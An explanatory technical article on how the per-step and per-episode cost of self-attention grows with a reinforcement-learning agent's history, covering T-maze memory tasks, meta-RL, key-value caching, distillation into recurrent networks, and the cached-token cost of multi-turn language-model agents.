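# The cost of attention over an agent's history, and what linear attention gives up to reduce it

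## Agents that act on their whole history

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents need a memory because their current input leaves out information relevant to the choice. One way to provide it is self-attention, the core operation of transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. An agent that uses self-attention compares its current situation with everything it has received so far, so each decision takes more computation than the last. Linear attention reduces this computation by replacing the growing record with a summary of fixed size.

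### States, observations and histories

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a horizon $T$, the number of decisions in one run, or episode. At timestep $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means adjusting the policy to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards.

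A decision process is Markov if the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An agent that sees the full state can therefore act just as well without remembering the past.

Most agents cannot see the full state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the environment still has states that follow the Markov rule, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which may leave part of the state out. Two different states can then produce the same observation and call for different actions. What the agent still has is its history,

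$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, r_1, \; o_2, a_2, r_2, \; \ldots, \; o_t),$$

and the best policy in general is a function of all of it, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. Such a policy is history-dependent.

### The T-maze

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) brought a small task into reinforcement learning that shows the problem with few other complications. The agent starts at one end of a corridor. At the far end is a T-junction, with a goal to the north or south (later versions use doors). The agent's first observation is a three-bit signal, 011 or 110, that indicates which way the goal lies. It then observes 101 everywhere else in the corridor and 010 at the junction. The right choice gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1.

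The full state here consists of the agent's position and which door is right. If the agent could observe both, the task would be trivial. But the junction looks the same whichever door is right, so a memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, has to guess. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) built a version in which the best possible return is 1.0 and the best memoryless policy gets 0.5 by guessing.

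A fixed window of recent observations does not help unless the window is as long as the corridor. An agent that keeps the last 20 observations in a corridor of 50 loses the signal less than halfway along, and from then on every observation in its window is 101. Ni and colleagues define a policy's memory length as the smallest number of recent steps that determines its actions. They prove that the shortest memory length among optimal policies is at most the larger of two quantities: how far back the expected reward depends on the history, and how far back the next observation does. In an MDP both are at most one step, so the present state is enough. In their T-maze the memory length equals the whole horizon.

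Solving the maze, though, requires remembering only one bit from the first step to the last. Bakker trained agents on it, with ten runs at each of several corridor lengths from 5 to 70. The agent with a lookup table and a single memory bit that it could switch on or off did worst, although the task requires no more memory than that. An agent with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network described below, succeeded in every run up to length 50 and did gradually worse at longer lengths. Bakker's explanation is that the table-based learner never computes how its final reward depends on what it did with the bit many steps earlier, so it has little to guide its learning. A network can likewise have plenty of memory and still fail to learn to store the right information in it.

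An agent can fail to learn a T-maze for reasons other than poor memory. Ni and colleagues distinguish memory, the recall of a distant event, from credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action led to a reward. In their passive maze the agent receives the signal at its starting square, so the task tests memory alone. In the active maze the signal lies one step to the left, and the agent has to fetch it before heading right. The step left is rewarded only at the end. Transformer agents solved passive mazes up to 1,500 steps long, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze both failed at 250. Since the transformers could remember over far longer passive mazes, Ni and colleagues attributed their failure in the active maze to credit assignment.

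### Several episodes in one task

Memory also lets an agent learn a new task while its network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent over many tasks so that it adapts to an unfamiliar one from its history. Each task is an MDP drawn from a task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$, which is a set of environments together with their probabilities. Recent work often calls meta-RL of this kind in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to early meta-RL systems.

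A modified T-maze shows why an agent needs to remember earlier episodes. The maze gives no signal, the same door stays correct for four episodes, and the reward is 4 for the correct door and −3 for the wrong one. There are two equally likely tasks, one where the left door is correct and one where the right door is. In the first episode the agent can only guess, so its expected reward is 0.5. The reward it receives reveals the correct door, so an agent that remembers it earns 4 in each of the remaining three episodes, for an expected total of 12.5. An agent whose memory is erased after each episode has to guess all four times and has an expected total of 2.

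The agent in this example may see its own position perfectly, but it cannot see which task it is in. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes meta-RL in general as a POMDP whose hidden state contains the identity of the task. The observation at each step has to include the previous action and reward, because rewards help distinguish one task from another. The best policy therefore depends on the history, or on a summary of it that keeps everything relevant. One such summary is the probability of each task given the history so far. In the two-door maze, this is a single number that starts at one half and jumps to 0 or 1 after the first door opens.

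Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave the set-up its usual form. Their training procedure draws a task from the distribution and lets the agent play several episodes in it. The agent's memory carries over from one episode to the next, and the procedure clears it only when a new task begins. The quantity to maximise is the reward over the whole series,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \right],$$

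where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $T$ counts the decisions in all the episodes together. The name RL² refers to the two kinds of learning involved. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights slowly, over many tasks, and the trained network then learns quickly within one task by changing only its memory. Because early episodes count towards the same total as late ones, the agent has a reason to explore first and use what it finds afterwards. In the authors' visual maze task, where the layout and the target stay put for the length of a trial, the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second.

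Duan and colleagues call such a series a trial. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) call it a meta-episode in *SplAgger*, a study of memory architectures for meta-RL. One of their test environments is a T-maze with a signal, a 100-step corridor, random bits mixed into the corridor observations as a distraction, and the rewards of 4 and −3 used above. A meta-episode has four episodes, so the agent's history is about 400 steps long by the last door. Histories in meta-RL routinely grow this way, because each extra episode that gives the agent a chance to adapt also lengthens the history it adapts from.

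### Recurrent networks and self-attention

A policy that depends on the history needs a network that accepts inputs of any length. Let $x_t$ be a vector that encodes the observation at step $t$ and, in meta-RL, the previous action and reward.

A recurrent neural network folds each new input into a memory of fixed size:

$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t).$$

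The vector $m_t$ is the recurrent state. The agent uses it in place of the whole history, so it can discard $x_t$ after each update. In the T-maze, the first update must store the signal in $m_1$, and each of the next hundred must preserve it. Training is hard because the error that teaches the network to store the signal must pass back through all those updates, and in simple recurrent networks it tends to shrink toward zero or grow uncontrollably. The LSTM reduces the problem with memory cells that pass the error back unchanged and learned gates that control what enters and leaves them.

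Self-attention keeps the steps separate. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, based their whole architecture on it. Three learned matrices turn each input into three vectors: a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. The query encodes what the current step is looking for, the key what a step can be found by, and the value what it contributes once found. To produce an output at step $t$, the network takes the dot product of $q_t$ with the key of every step so far, converts these scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

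$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,i} \, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}.$$

The softmax function converts scores to weights, and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. A dot product adds up $d_h$ terms, so its size tends to grow with $d_h$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ offsets this growth, because very large scores would put almost all the weight on one step early in training and leave the network with gradients too small to learn from.

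At the junction of a 100-step corridor, the agent compares its query with 101 keys, one from the signal and 100 from steps that contain nothing useful. If all the scores are equal, the signal gets a weight of about 0.01 and barely affects the average. If training has led the network to give the signal a score of 5 and everything else 0, the signal's weight is $e^5/(e^5+100)$, or about 0.60. At a score of 10 it is above 0.995, and the output is very nearly the signal's own value vector. The exponential lets one step outweigh a hundred others, however far the signal is from the junction. The calculation also ignores the order of the steps, so transformers add an encoding of each step's position to its input.

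A transformer runs several of these operations side by side, called heads, and stacks them in layers, with a small network applied to each step separately in between. With the queries, keys and values of all $T$ steps as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, one head in one layer computes

$$Y = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + B\right)V .$$

The causal mask $B$ is 0 where a step attends to itself or an earlier step, and $-\infty$ where it would attend to a later one. The softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero, so row $t$ of the result depends only on steps 1 to $t$.

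### Acting and training

Vaswani and colleagues call a model auto-regressive when it takes its own earlier outputs as input for the next one. A language model does this with words, and an agent does it with actions. An agent's action $a_t$ also changes what it observes next, so $x_{t+1}$ does not exist until the environment has responded. In the maze without a signal, the agent cannot work out its second choice of door before making the first, because the second depends on the reward for the first. The agent therefore has to make its decisions one at a time, each with a fresh computation on a history one step longer than before.

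During training, by contrast, every input in a finished meta-episode is already in storage, so a transformer can process all $T$ steps in a single pass with the matrix formula above. The mask restricts row $t$ to what the agent had at step $t$, so the pass reproduces the whole sequence of decisions. The learning algorithm then runs a backward pass to work out how to change the weights. A recurrent network gains much less from having the data in storage, since it cannot compute $m_t$ before $m_{t-1}$. This is one of the main reasons Vaswani and colleagues give for dropping recurrence. The transformer has this advantage only in training. An agent in the middle of an episode has only one new step to process, so only the computations within that step can run in parallel.

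Processing a whole sequence and choosing one action take different amounts of computation and memory, so a formula for the first can mislead about the second. *AGaLiTe* (Pramanik, Elelimy and colleagues, 2023), which presents attention mechanisms for agents that learn while they act, defines inference cost as the cost of processing a single element of the sequence. For an agent, this is the per-step cost, meaning the computation and memory needed to produce one action at timestep $t$.

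Researchers state such costs in $O(\cdot)$ notation, which describes how a quantity grows and ignores constant factors and smaller terms. A cost is $O(t)$ if it is at most some fixed multiple of $t$ for all large $t$, $O(t^2)$ if it is at most some fixed multiple of $t^2$ for all large $t$, and $O(1)$ if it stays below a fixed limit however large $t$ becomes. A recurrent network's per-step cost is $O(1)$ in the length of the history because the update from $m_{t-1}$ to $m_t$ takes the same computation at every step. With self-attention, the per-step cost grows with $t$, at a rate that depends on what the agent keeps from one decision to the next.

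## What one decision costs with full self-attention

Papers on reinforcement learning often give this rate as quadratic. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) states that a recurrent network uses O(1) memory and computation per timestep, while attention generally requires O(t²) of both. *SplAgger*, also by Beck and colleagues, repeats these figures and adds that they hold "for autoregressive inference", as when an agent chooses actions one at a time. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) states that a transformer's runtime per step usually scales quadratically with the sequence length L, and its comparison of architectures lists transformer inference as O(L²). *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a form of linear attention, made the claim earlier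 and explained that computation per timestep grows with the square of the current length "because attention must be computed for all previous timesteps".

In SplAgger's 400-step T-maze, the last decision would take 16 times as much computation as the hundredth if computation per decision grew in proportion to $t^2$, and 4 times as much if it grew in proportion to $t$.

### Where the square comes from

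At step $t$, one attention head in one layer needs only $t$ comparisons to produce its newest output. A comparison is the dot product of one query with one key.

The square arises because transformers stack layers. In the second layer, the key for step $i$ is a projection of what the first layer produced at step $i$, and the first layer produced that by attending to steps 1 to $i$. To obtain all the second-layer keys from the raw history, the network needs the first layer's output at every step, which takes

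$$1 + 2 + \cdots + t = \frac{t(t+1)}{2}$$

comparisons. At step 150 of the T-maze, halfway through the second episode, that is 11,325 comparisons in each head, against the 150 that involve the current query. Many implementations make even more. They fill in the whole score matrix, all $t^2$ entries, and then apply the causal mask, which discards nearly half of them. Both counts are O(t²).

This argument applies only to transformers with more than one layer. In a one-layer transformer, each key depends only on its own step's input, so an agent would need just $t$ comparisons to choose an action even if it rebuilt every key from scratch. In a deeper network, every layer below the top one needs the full triangle of comparisons. The top layer needs only the last row of that triangle, although standard code computes the other rows too.

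So the O(t²) figure is correct for an agent that runs the network over its whole history at every decision, which is called recomputation. The published claims hold if the agent has no alternative to recomputation.

### The key-value cache

The causal mask makes the network's output at step $i$ independent of anything that happens later. As long as the weights stay the same, the first layer's output for the signal at the start of the T-maze is identical at step 2 and at step 400. Recomputing it at every step from 2 to 400 therefore produces the same numbers 399 times.

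An agent can instead store the key and value of each step, in every head and layer, the first time it computes them. This store is the key-value cache. At step $t$ the agent then does the following in each layer:

1. It projects the new step's input into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$.
2. It appends $k_t$ and $v_t$ to the cache, which already holds those of the previous $t-1$ steps.
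3. It compares $q_t$ with all $t$ keys, applies the softmax and averages the $t$ values.
4. It passes the result through the small network that follows, and on to the next layer.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that computing the newest output requires the keys and values of every step but only one query, $q_t$. Each head in each layer makes $t$ comparisons, so the computation per step is O(t).

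*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) reports this reduction for a meta-RL agent. The paper replaces the recurrent network of RL² with a transformer that receives the entire history of the meta-episode, and reports that caching lowers the inference complexity at step $t$ from O(t²) to O(t). Papers on language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, give the same figures. For example, *CryptoGen* (2026) gives the complexity of attention per step as O(t²) with recomputation and O(t) with stored keys and values.

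For the reason given above, the cache is exact, and *Prompt Cache* (2023) notes that it leaves the accuracy of causal language models unchanged. The cache is also older than some of the claims it contradicts. *Prompt Cache* credits it to a 2022 paper by Pope and colleagues, but Katharopoulos and colleagues had already built one in 2020. The supplement to their paper describes a softmax transformer that saves all its keys and values, which makes it much faster than the ordinary kind, whose computation per step the main text calls quadratic. Their ordinary transformer was the default implementation in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and it did no caching. For researchers who ran such code unmodified, O(t²) accurately described the computation per step.

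This saving is impossible without the mask. If an agent treated its history as an unordered set and let every step attend to every other, each new step would change the first layer's output for all the old steps. The network would then have to redo about $t^2$ comparisons in each lower layer at each decision, so the published figure is right for that agent.

### Adding up an episode

The episode cost is the per-step cost summed over all $T$ decisions. Counting only the comparisons that the causal mask allows, per head and per layer, recomputation takes

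$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t(t+1)}{2} = \frac{T(T+1)(T+2)}{6} \approx \frac{T^3}{6},$$

and a cached agent takes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t = \frac{T(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{T^2}{2}.$$

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the same orders of growth for language models. Generating $n$ tokens takes O(n³) attention operations without a cache and O(n²) with one. The cache also reduces the total work in the small networks between the attention layers from O(n²) to O(n), because they process each token only once instead of again at every decision.

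The table gives the counts for four lengths: one pass along a 100-step corridor, SplAgger's meta-episode of four such passes, the longest passive maze that Ni and colleagues' transformers solved, and the longest meta-RL episodes in Lu and colleagues' experiments, at 6,400 steps.

| Decisions in the episode | Comparisons with recomputation | Comparisons with a cache | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 171,700 | 5,050 | 34 |
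| 400 | 10,746,800 | 80,200 | 134 |
| 1,500 | 563,625,500 | 1,125,750 | 501 |
| 6,400 | 43,711,148,800 | 20,483,200 | 2,134 |

Over an episode of $T$ steps, recomputation takes exactly $(T+2)/3$ times as many comparisons as a cache, so a cache saves more in longer episodes. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the total by about eight with recomputation and by about four with a cache. At 6,400 steps, recomputation takes 43.7 billion comparisons and a cache takes 20.5 million, in every head of every layer.

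### How much of this shows up as time

Caching saves less time than the number of comparisons would suggest. Katharopoulos and colleagues trained transformers to draw images one value at a time, with each value serving as input for the next, and timed a softmax transformer producing a single image with and without a cache. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, an ordinary processor (CPU) took 8,651 seconds with recomputation and 72 with the cache. The cache made it 120 times faster, while the comparison count alone would suggest a factor of about 1,000. A graphics processor (GPU), which does many calculations in parallel, took 300 seconds with recomputation and 70 with the cache. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, the GPU took 10.2 seconds with recomputation and 10.4 with the cache, so caching saved no time.

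Part of the explanation is that recomputation processes the whole history in parallel on the GPU, whereas a cached decision leaves much of the GPU idle. When Katharopoulos and colleagues measured throughput instead, with each model generating as many images at once as it could, the cache increased throughput 17-fold on MNIST and 80-fold on CIFAR-10.

Attention over the history is also only part of the work in a decision. Let $D$ be the width of the network, the number of entries in the vector that represents each step. In a common design, the small network between attention layers has a hidden layer four times as wide. That network and the projections into queries, keys, values and outputs then take about $12D^2$ multiplications per layer, however long the history. Comparing the query with $t$ cached keys and averaging $t$ values takes about $2tD$ multiplications across all heads, which exceeds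 the rest of the layer's work only after step $6D$.

Katharopoulos and colleagues used $D = 256$, which puts the crossover at step 1,536. A cached transformer of that size playing SplAgger's T-maze would do only about a quarter more arithmetic at the last door than at the first step. The CIFAR-10 timings are consistent with this. A version with linear attention, whose per-step computation does not grow, took 45 seconds on the CPU, so the growing history explains little more than a third of the cached model's 72 seconds. With histories of a few hundred steps, a cached transformer does nearly the same amount of computation at every decision, and the linear growth becomes important only over thousands of steps.

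### Memory

The cache replaces repeated computation with storage. It holds two vectors per step in each head, so its size for a network with $N$ layers is

$$2 \, N D \rho \, t \text{ bytes},$$

where $\rho$ is the number of bytes per stored number. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) gives this formula for language models. For eight layers of width 256 and four-byte numbers, the cache takes 6.6 megabytes at step 400 and 105 megabytes at step 6,400. Large models pay far more. How To Scale Your Model works out the cache of LLaMA 2-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, at 6.7 gigabytes for a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the space its weights take up.

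The size of the cache also limits speed. A single decision requires the processor to load every key for just one query, whereas a full pass over a sequence uses each loaded key for many queries. *How To Scale Your Model* concludes that memory bandwidth always limits the speed of attention during generation, so each step takes at least as long as the combined size of the cache and the weights divided by that bandwidth. This lower bound grows linearly with $t$.

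Several designs shrink the cache. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. LLaMA-3 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts its cache to a quarter. In multi-query attention, all the query heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention stores one compressed vector per step and reconstructs the keys and values from it. These designs store less per step, but the cache still grows linearly with the history.

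Memory grows quadratically with the number of steps when a program stores the attention matrix, the table of weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ for every pair of steps. Programs usually store it for training, because the ordinary way of computing gradients needs the full matrix, as Katharopoulos and colleagues note. In their test of a forward and backward pass on a GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory, softmax attention could handle at most 4,096 elements. With eight heads in each of eight layers, the matrices for 6,400 steps would take up about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, a hundred times the size of the corresponding cache.

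Agents can also store the matrix while acting, although they don't need to. The caching scheme that Bhatia and colleagues describe keeps the $(t-1) \times (t-1)$ matrix of earlier scores and appends $t$ new ones at each step. This reduces the computation to O(t) if the earlier keys and values are also available, but the stored matrix still grows as $t^2$. Each new output depends only on the newest row, so the agent can discard that row once it has averaged the values.

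Memory-efficient attention applies the same idea to full passes. The softmax average is a ratio of two sums,

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{s_{t,i}} \, v_i}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{t,i}}},$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the score of step $i$ for the query at step $t$. A program can work through the scores a block at a time, add each block's contribution to the running sums and then throw the block away. If training later needs the weights for the gradient, the program computes them again from the queries and keys. Flash Attention, a widely used implementation, works this way, and How To Scale Your Model notes that it never writes the attention matrix back to the processor's main memory. The number of comparisons stays the same, and the memory for a pass over $T$ steps falls from O(T²) to O(T).

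The published claim is weaker for memory than for computation, because even an agent that recomputes everything at every decision can do so with memory proportional to $t$.

### When the cache is out of date

A cached key is useful only while it equals the key that the network would compute now. Four common situations break that equality.

**Weights that change during the episode.** Every key depends on the weights, since $k_i = W_K x_i$ in the first layer and later layers build on that result. After a training update, a query computed with the new weights is compared with keys computed with the old ones, which gives an output that neither network would produce. This doesn't happen when a meta-RL agent is in use, because its weights stay fixed while it adapts, but it often happens in training. Lu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which an algorithm collects fixed-length stretches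 of experience from many copies of the environment and updates the weights after each round. Episodes are often much longer than a stretch, so many are still running when the weights change.

To keep the cache exact, an agent must rebuild it after each weight update with one pass over the history so far. With 6,400 decisions and an update every 128 steps, this adds about 331 million comparisons to the 20.5 million for acting. The total is 17 times that of an agent with fixed weights, but less than a hundredth of the number needed to recompute the cache at every step. Alternatively, the agent can keep the old entries and accept an error that depends on how far the weights have moved. A recurrent state carried across an update contains the same kind of error.

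**A sliding window in a deep network.** Suppose an agent gives the network only its last $w$ steps. When the oldest step drops out, the first layer's output for each remaining step changes, because that output was an average that included the dropped step. The second layer's keys are computed from these outputs, so they change too. An exact calculation then needs $w(w+1)/2$ comparisons per head in each layer below the top one at every decision, or 5,050 for a window of 100.

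An agent can instead apply the window separately inside each layer, so that each step attends to the last $w$ cached keys of that layer. This takes only O(w) computation per layer, as *Context Compaction for World Models* notes, but it gives a different network. A step's output in the first layer draws on the $w$ most recent inputs, the second layer draws on $w$ such outputs, and so on. With four layers and a window of 100, information can reach a step from as far as 396 steps back. In a memory test such as the T-maze, such an agent could in principle use a signal that had left its window long before.

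**Positions that shift.** Because position encodings are part of the input, the cache also depends on how the agent numbers its steps. If it numbers them from the start of the meta-episode, as Bhatia and colleagues' agent does, each step keeps the same number and the cache stays valid. If it numbers them from the start of a moving window, or backwards from the present, every number and every key changes at each decision, even in a network with one layer. Encodings that add a term for the distance $t - i$ to the score avoid this because they don't change the keys.

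An agent might edit its history, for example by deleting the uninformative corridor steps of its first episode or replacing them with a summary. Cached entries before the edit remain correct, but those after it are out of date, since each was computed by attending to the steps that changed. If an agent at step 400 alters step 300, it has to redo the 35,350 comparisons for steps 300 to 400. If it alters the first step, it has to redo all 80,200. *5.3 Caching*, part of a guide by the AI hosting company Baseten, describes the same limit on reusing caches between requests to a language model, because a single new token changes how the model represents everything after it. Baseten adds that researchers are working on reusing stored entries from the middle of a sequence, which requires correcting their positions and recomputing some of them.

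In each of these cases, the agent does a quadratic amount of computation whenever it rebuilds the cache. If it has to rebuild at every step, it does O(t²) computation per step, and the total for the episode returns to O(T³).

### Three costs that are all called quadratic

The word "quadratic" can refer to the number of comparisons in one decision without a cache, in a whole episode with a cache, or in one training pass over a finished episode. In the 400-step T-maze, the last decision without a cache takes 80,200 comparisons, as do all 400 decisions together with a cache and a single masked pass over the stored episode. The three counts are equal for any episode length because each one counts the pairs formed by a step and itself or an earlier step.

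The same 80,200 comparisons produce one action without a cache and 400 actions with one, an average of about 200 comparisons per action. The training pass also produces 400 outputs, but only once the episode is over.

Papers do not always make clear whether they mean the computation and memory for one decision or for a whole sequence. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that caching reduces total inference computation from quadratic to linear in the sequence length, and also that each token then takes O(t) computation. Both can be true only if "total" refers to a single token, because O(t) computation per token adds up to a quadratic total over the sequence. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on memory for meta-RL, states that transformer agents retrieve from past trajectories with quadratic memory and computation. The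 computation is quadratic over an episode or a training pass, and the memory is quadratic if the program stores the attention matrix. For one decision by a cached agent, both are linear.

Lu and colleagues' comparison of architectures lists the transformer as O(L²) for both training and inference. The training entry is correct, but the inference entry should be O(L) for a transformer with a valid cache, because that column gives compute per step, as its O(1) for recurrent networks shows. The transformer still needs O(t) compute for each decision and O(T²) for the episode, compared with O(1) and O(T) for a recurrent network.

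## Where the cost is felt and how agents cut their history short

### Acting in order to learn

A language model learns to predict text from existing documents, so the time it takes to generate a token matters only once people use the model. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by acting in its environment, so more computation per step slows down both learning and use.

Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 10 billion steps on DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks in simulated 3D worlds. At that scale, one extra millisecond per decision adds 10 million seconds of computing, or about 116 days. Researchers shorten the wait by running many copies of the environment in parallel, but each copy has its own history and needs its own cache. One cache takes 105 megabytes at step 6,400, as worked out earlier,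 so a thousand copies need 105 gigabytes.

A robot also has a deadline for each decision, which is 20 milliseconds if it sends its motors 50 commands a second. Its weight and battery limit how powerful a computer it can carry. Training time depends on the average time per step, but the deadline applies to every step, so an agent with full attention can meet it for thousands of steps and then miss it because its history has grown too long.

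### A small network that acts and a large one that learns

*Efficient Transformers in Reinforcement Learning using Actor-Learner Distillation* (Parisotto and Salakhutdinov, 2021) offered an early answer to this problem. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov had found that a four-layer transformer agent learned a memory task in far fewer environment steps than a small LSTM, but took more wall-clock time. Each process running the transformer in the environment collected data over 15 times more slowly than one running the LSTM, so the learning algorithm spent most of its time waiting for data.

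Their method, actor-learner distillation, uses both networks:

1. Thirty actor processes, each on a single CPU thread, run the LSTM in copies of the environment and send back stretches of 20 steps.
2. A learner process on a GPU trains the transformer on this data with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The transformer never acts.
3. Other processes train the LSTM to imitate the transformer, and the actors regularly receive its new weights.

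The imitation step minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_A}\left[\sum_a \pi_A(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_A(a \mid s)}{\pi_L(a \mid s)}\right],$$

where $\pi_A$ is the actor's policy and $\pi_L$ the learner's. The sum is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and the average runs over situations that the actor meets. The same term also pulls the transformer towards the LSTM, which made training smoother. Of all the settings Parisotto and Salakhutdinov tried, the amount of imitation mattered most. Results improved until the LSTM processed about ten steps for each one the transformer processed, and eight imitation processes working in parallel made that ratio affordable.

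One test was the I-Maze, a close relative of the T-maze, in which the agent passes a signal near the start that indicates which of two far corners holds the reward. On a 9×9 grid, the distilled LSTM learned in far fewer environment steps than an LSTM trained alone, and it outperformed every other method in wall-clock time. On a 15×15 grid, an LSTM trained alone spent most of its 10 million steps near a success rate of 0.5, which is what an agent gets if it reaches a corner but ignores the signal. A comparison agent with an LSTM policy and a transformer that only estimated future reward did the same. The distilled LSTM rose above 0.5 about as quickly as the transformer. The comparison agent had networks of the same size, so the distilled LSTM's gain came from imitating the transformer's actions.

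The second test, Meta-Fetch, requires an agent to collect four identical-looking objects in a hidden order that it must discover by trial and error. The distilled LSTM kept close to the transformer early in training and then fell behind. Each curve averages only three runs, and both environments are small grid worlds, so the results support the method on simple memory tasks but provide little evidence about harder ones.

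The transformer in these tests kept only 64 past steps per layer. Its slowness therefore came from its size, four layers of width 256 compared with the LSTM's single layer of width 32, and a history that grew without limit would have widened the gap. Distillation removes both sources of slowness while the agent acts, because an LSTM does O(1) computation per step. In exchange, the agent has only the LSTM's fixed-size memory and can't look up anything that isn't stored there.

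### Language-model agents re-read their history at every turn

A language-model agent works in turns. At each turn, the model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as a command to run. It receives the result, and the next turn's input contains all of this again.

Suppose the agent starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. The input is 10,000 tokens at the first turn and 108,000 at the fiftieth. With a prompt of $P$ tokens and $u$ tokens added per turn, the total input over $T$ turns is

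$$PT + u\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2},$$

which for 50 turns is 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million tokens. Only 108,000 of these are new. The model has already read the other 2.84 million, over 96 percent, at least once.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of the load such agents put on servers, states that "the input size scales quadratically with the turn count". This is true of the total input over a session, but the input of a single turn grows linearly, as does a cached agent's computation per step.

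Companies that sell access to models store the keys and values of earlier turns and charge less for reading them than for new input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million read from the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets the price of storing new tokens for five minutes at 1.25 times the input price, which is $10 per million for this model. The table applies these prices to the example and leaves out the charge for the model's output.

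| Turns | Input tokens | New tokens | Cost without a cache | Cost with a cache | Part of the cached cost spent on old tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,950,000 | 108,000 | $23.60 | $1.65 | $0.57 |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | 208,000 | $87.20 | $4.22 | $2.14 |
| 200 | 41,800,000 | 408,000 | $334.40 | $12.36 | $8.28 |
| 400 | 163,600,000 | 808,000 | $1,308.80 | $40.64 | $32.56 |

The cache makes the 50-turn session 14 times cheaper. But the cost of old tokens still almost quadruples whenever the number of turns doubles, and from about turn 100 it exceeds the cost of new tokens. Because the discount divides the quadratic term by 40, an agent can run about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ times as many turns for the same spending on old tokens.

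Other prices change the constant factor in the cost. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $1 for cached tokens and $12.50 for writing new ones to the cache, so the 50-turn session costs $4.19 with a cache and $29.50 without. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input and cache prices double for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. The example passes that limit at turn 133, after which the bill grows faster than the token count.

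Prices reflect business decisions as well as computation, but the computation grows in the same way. In *Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation*, Okoshi, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace attention to a long prefix with a search through attention results that the model computes in advance for typical queries. Their method suits a fixed prefix, such as a rulebook that many users share, but an agent's history differs in every session and changes at every turn.

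### How fast real histories grow

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published runs of coding agents, which edit programs, run tests and read the results. The runs covered four combinations of two language models and two agent programs, with median lengths from 60 to 134 turns. Half of all tool results were shorter than about 300 tokens, and about one in a hundred was a huge log of the kind often blamed for long contexts. In a simulation of the cache, 98.6 percent of input tokens were repeated from earlier turns. Assuming that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, cost estimates that ignored the cache were about seven times too high on average.

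The number of turns explained 84 percent of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, and the average size of a tool result explained 4 percent. This is partly because the formula above squares the number of turns but not the tokens per turn. It also fits the differences among the four groups, since the group with the longest runs had the smallest tool results, with a median of 118 tokens.

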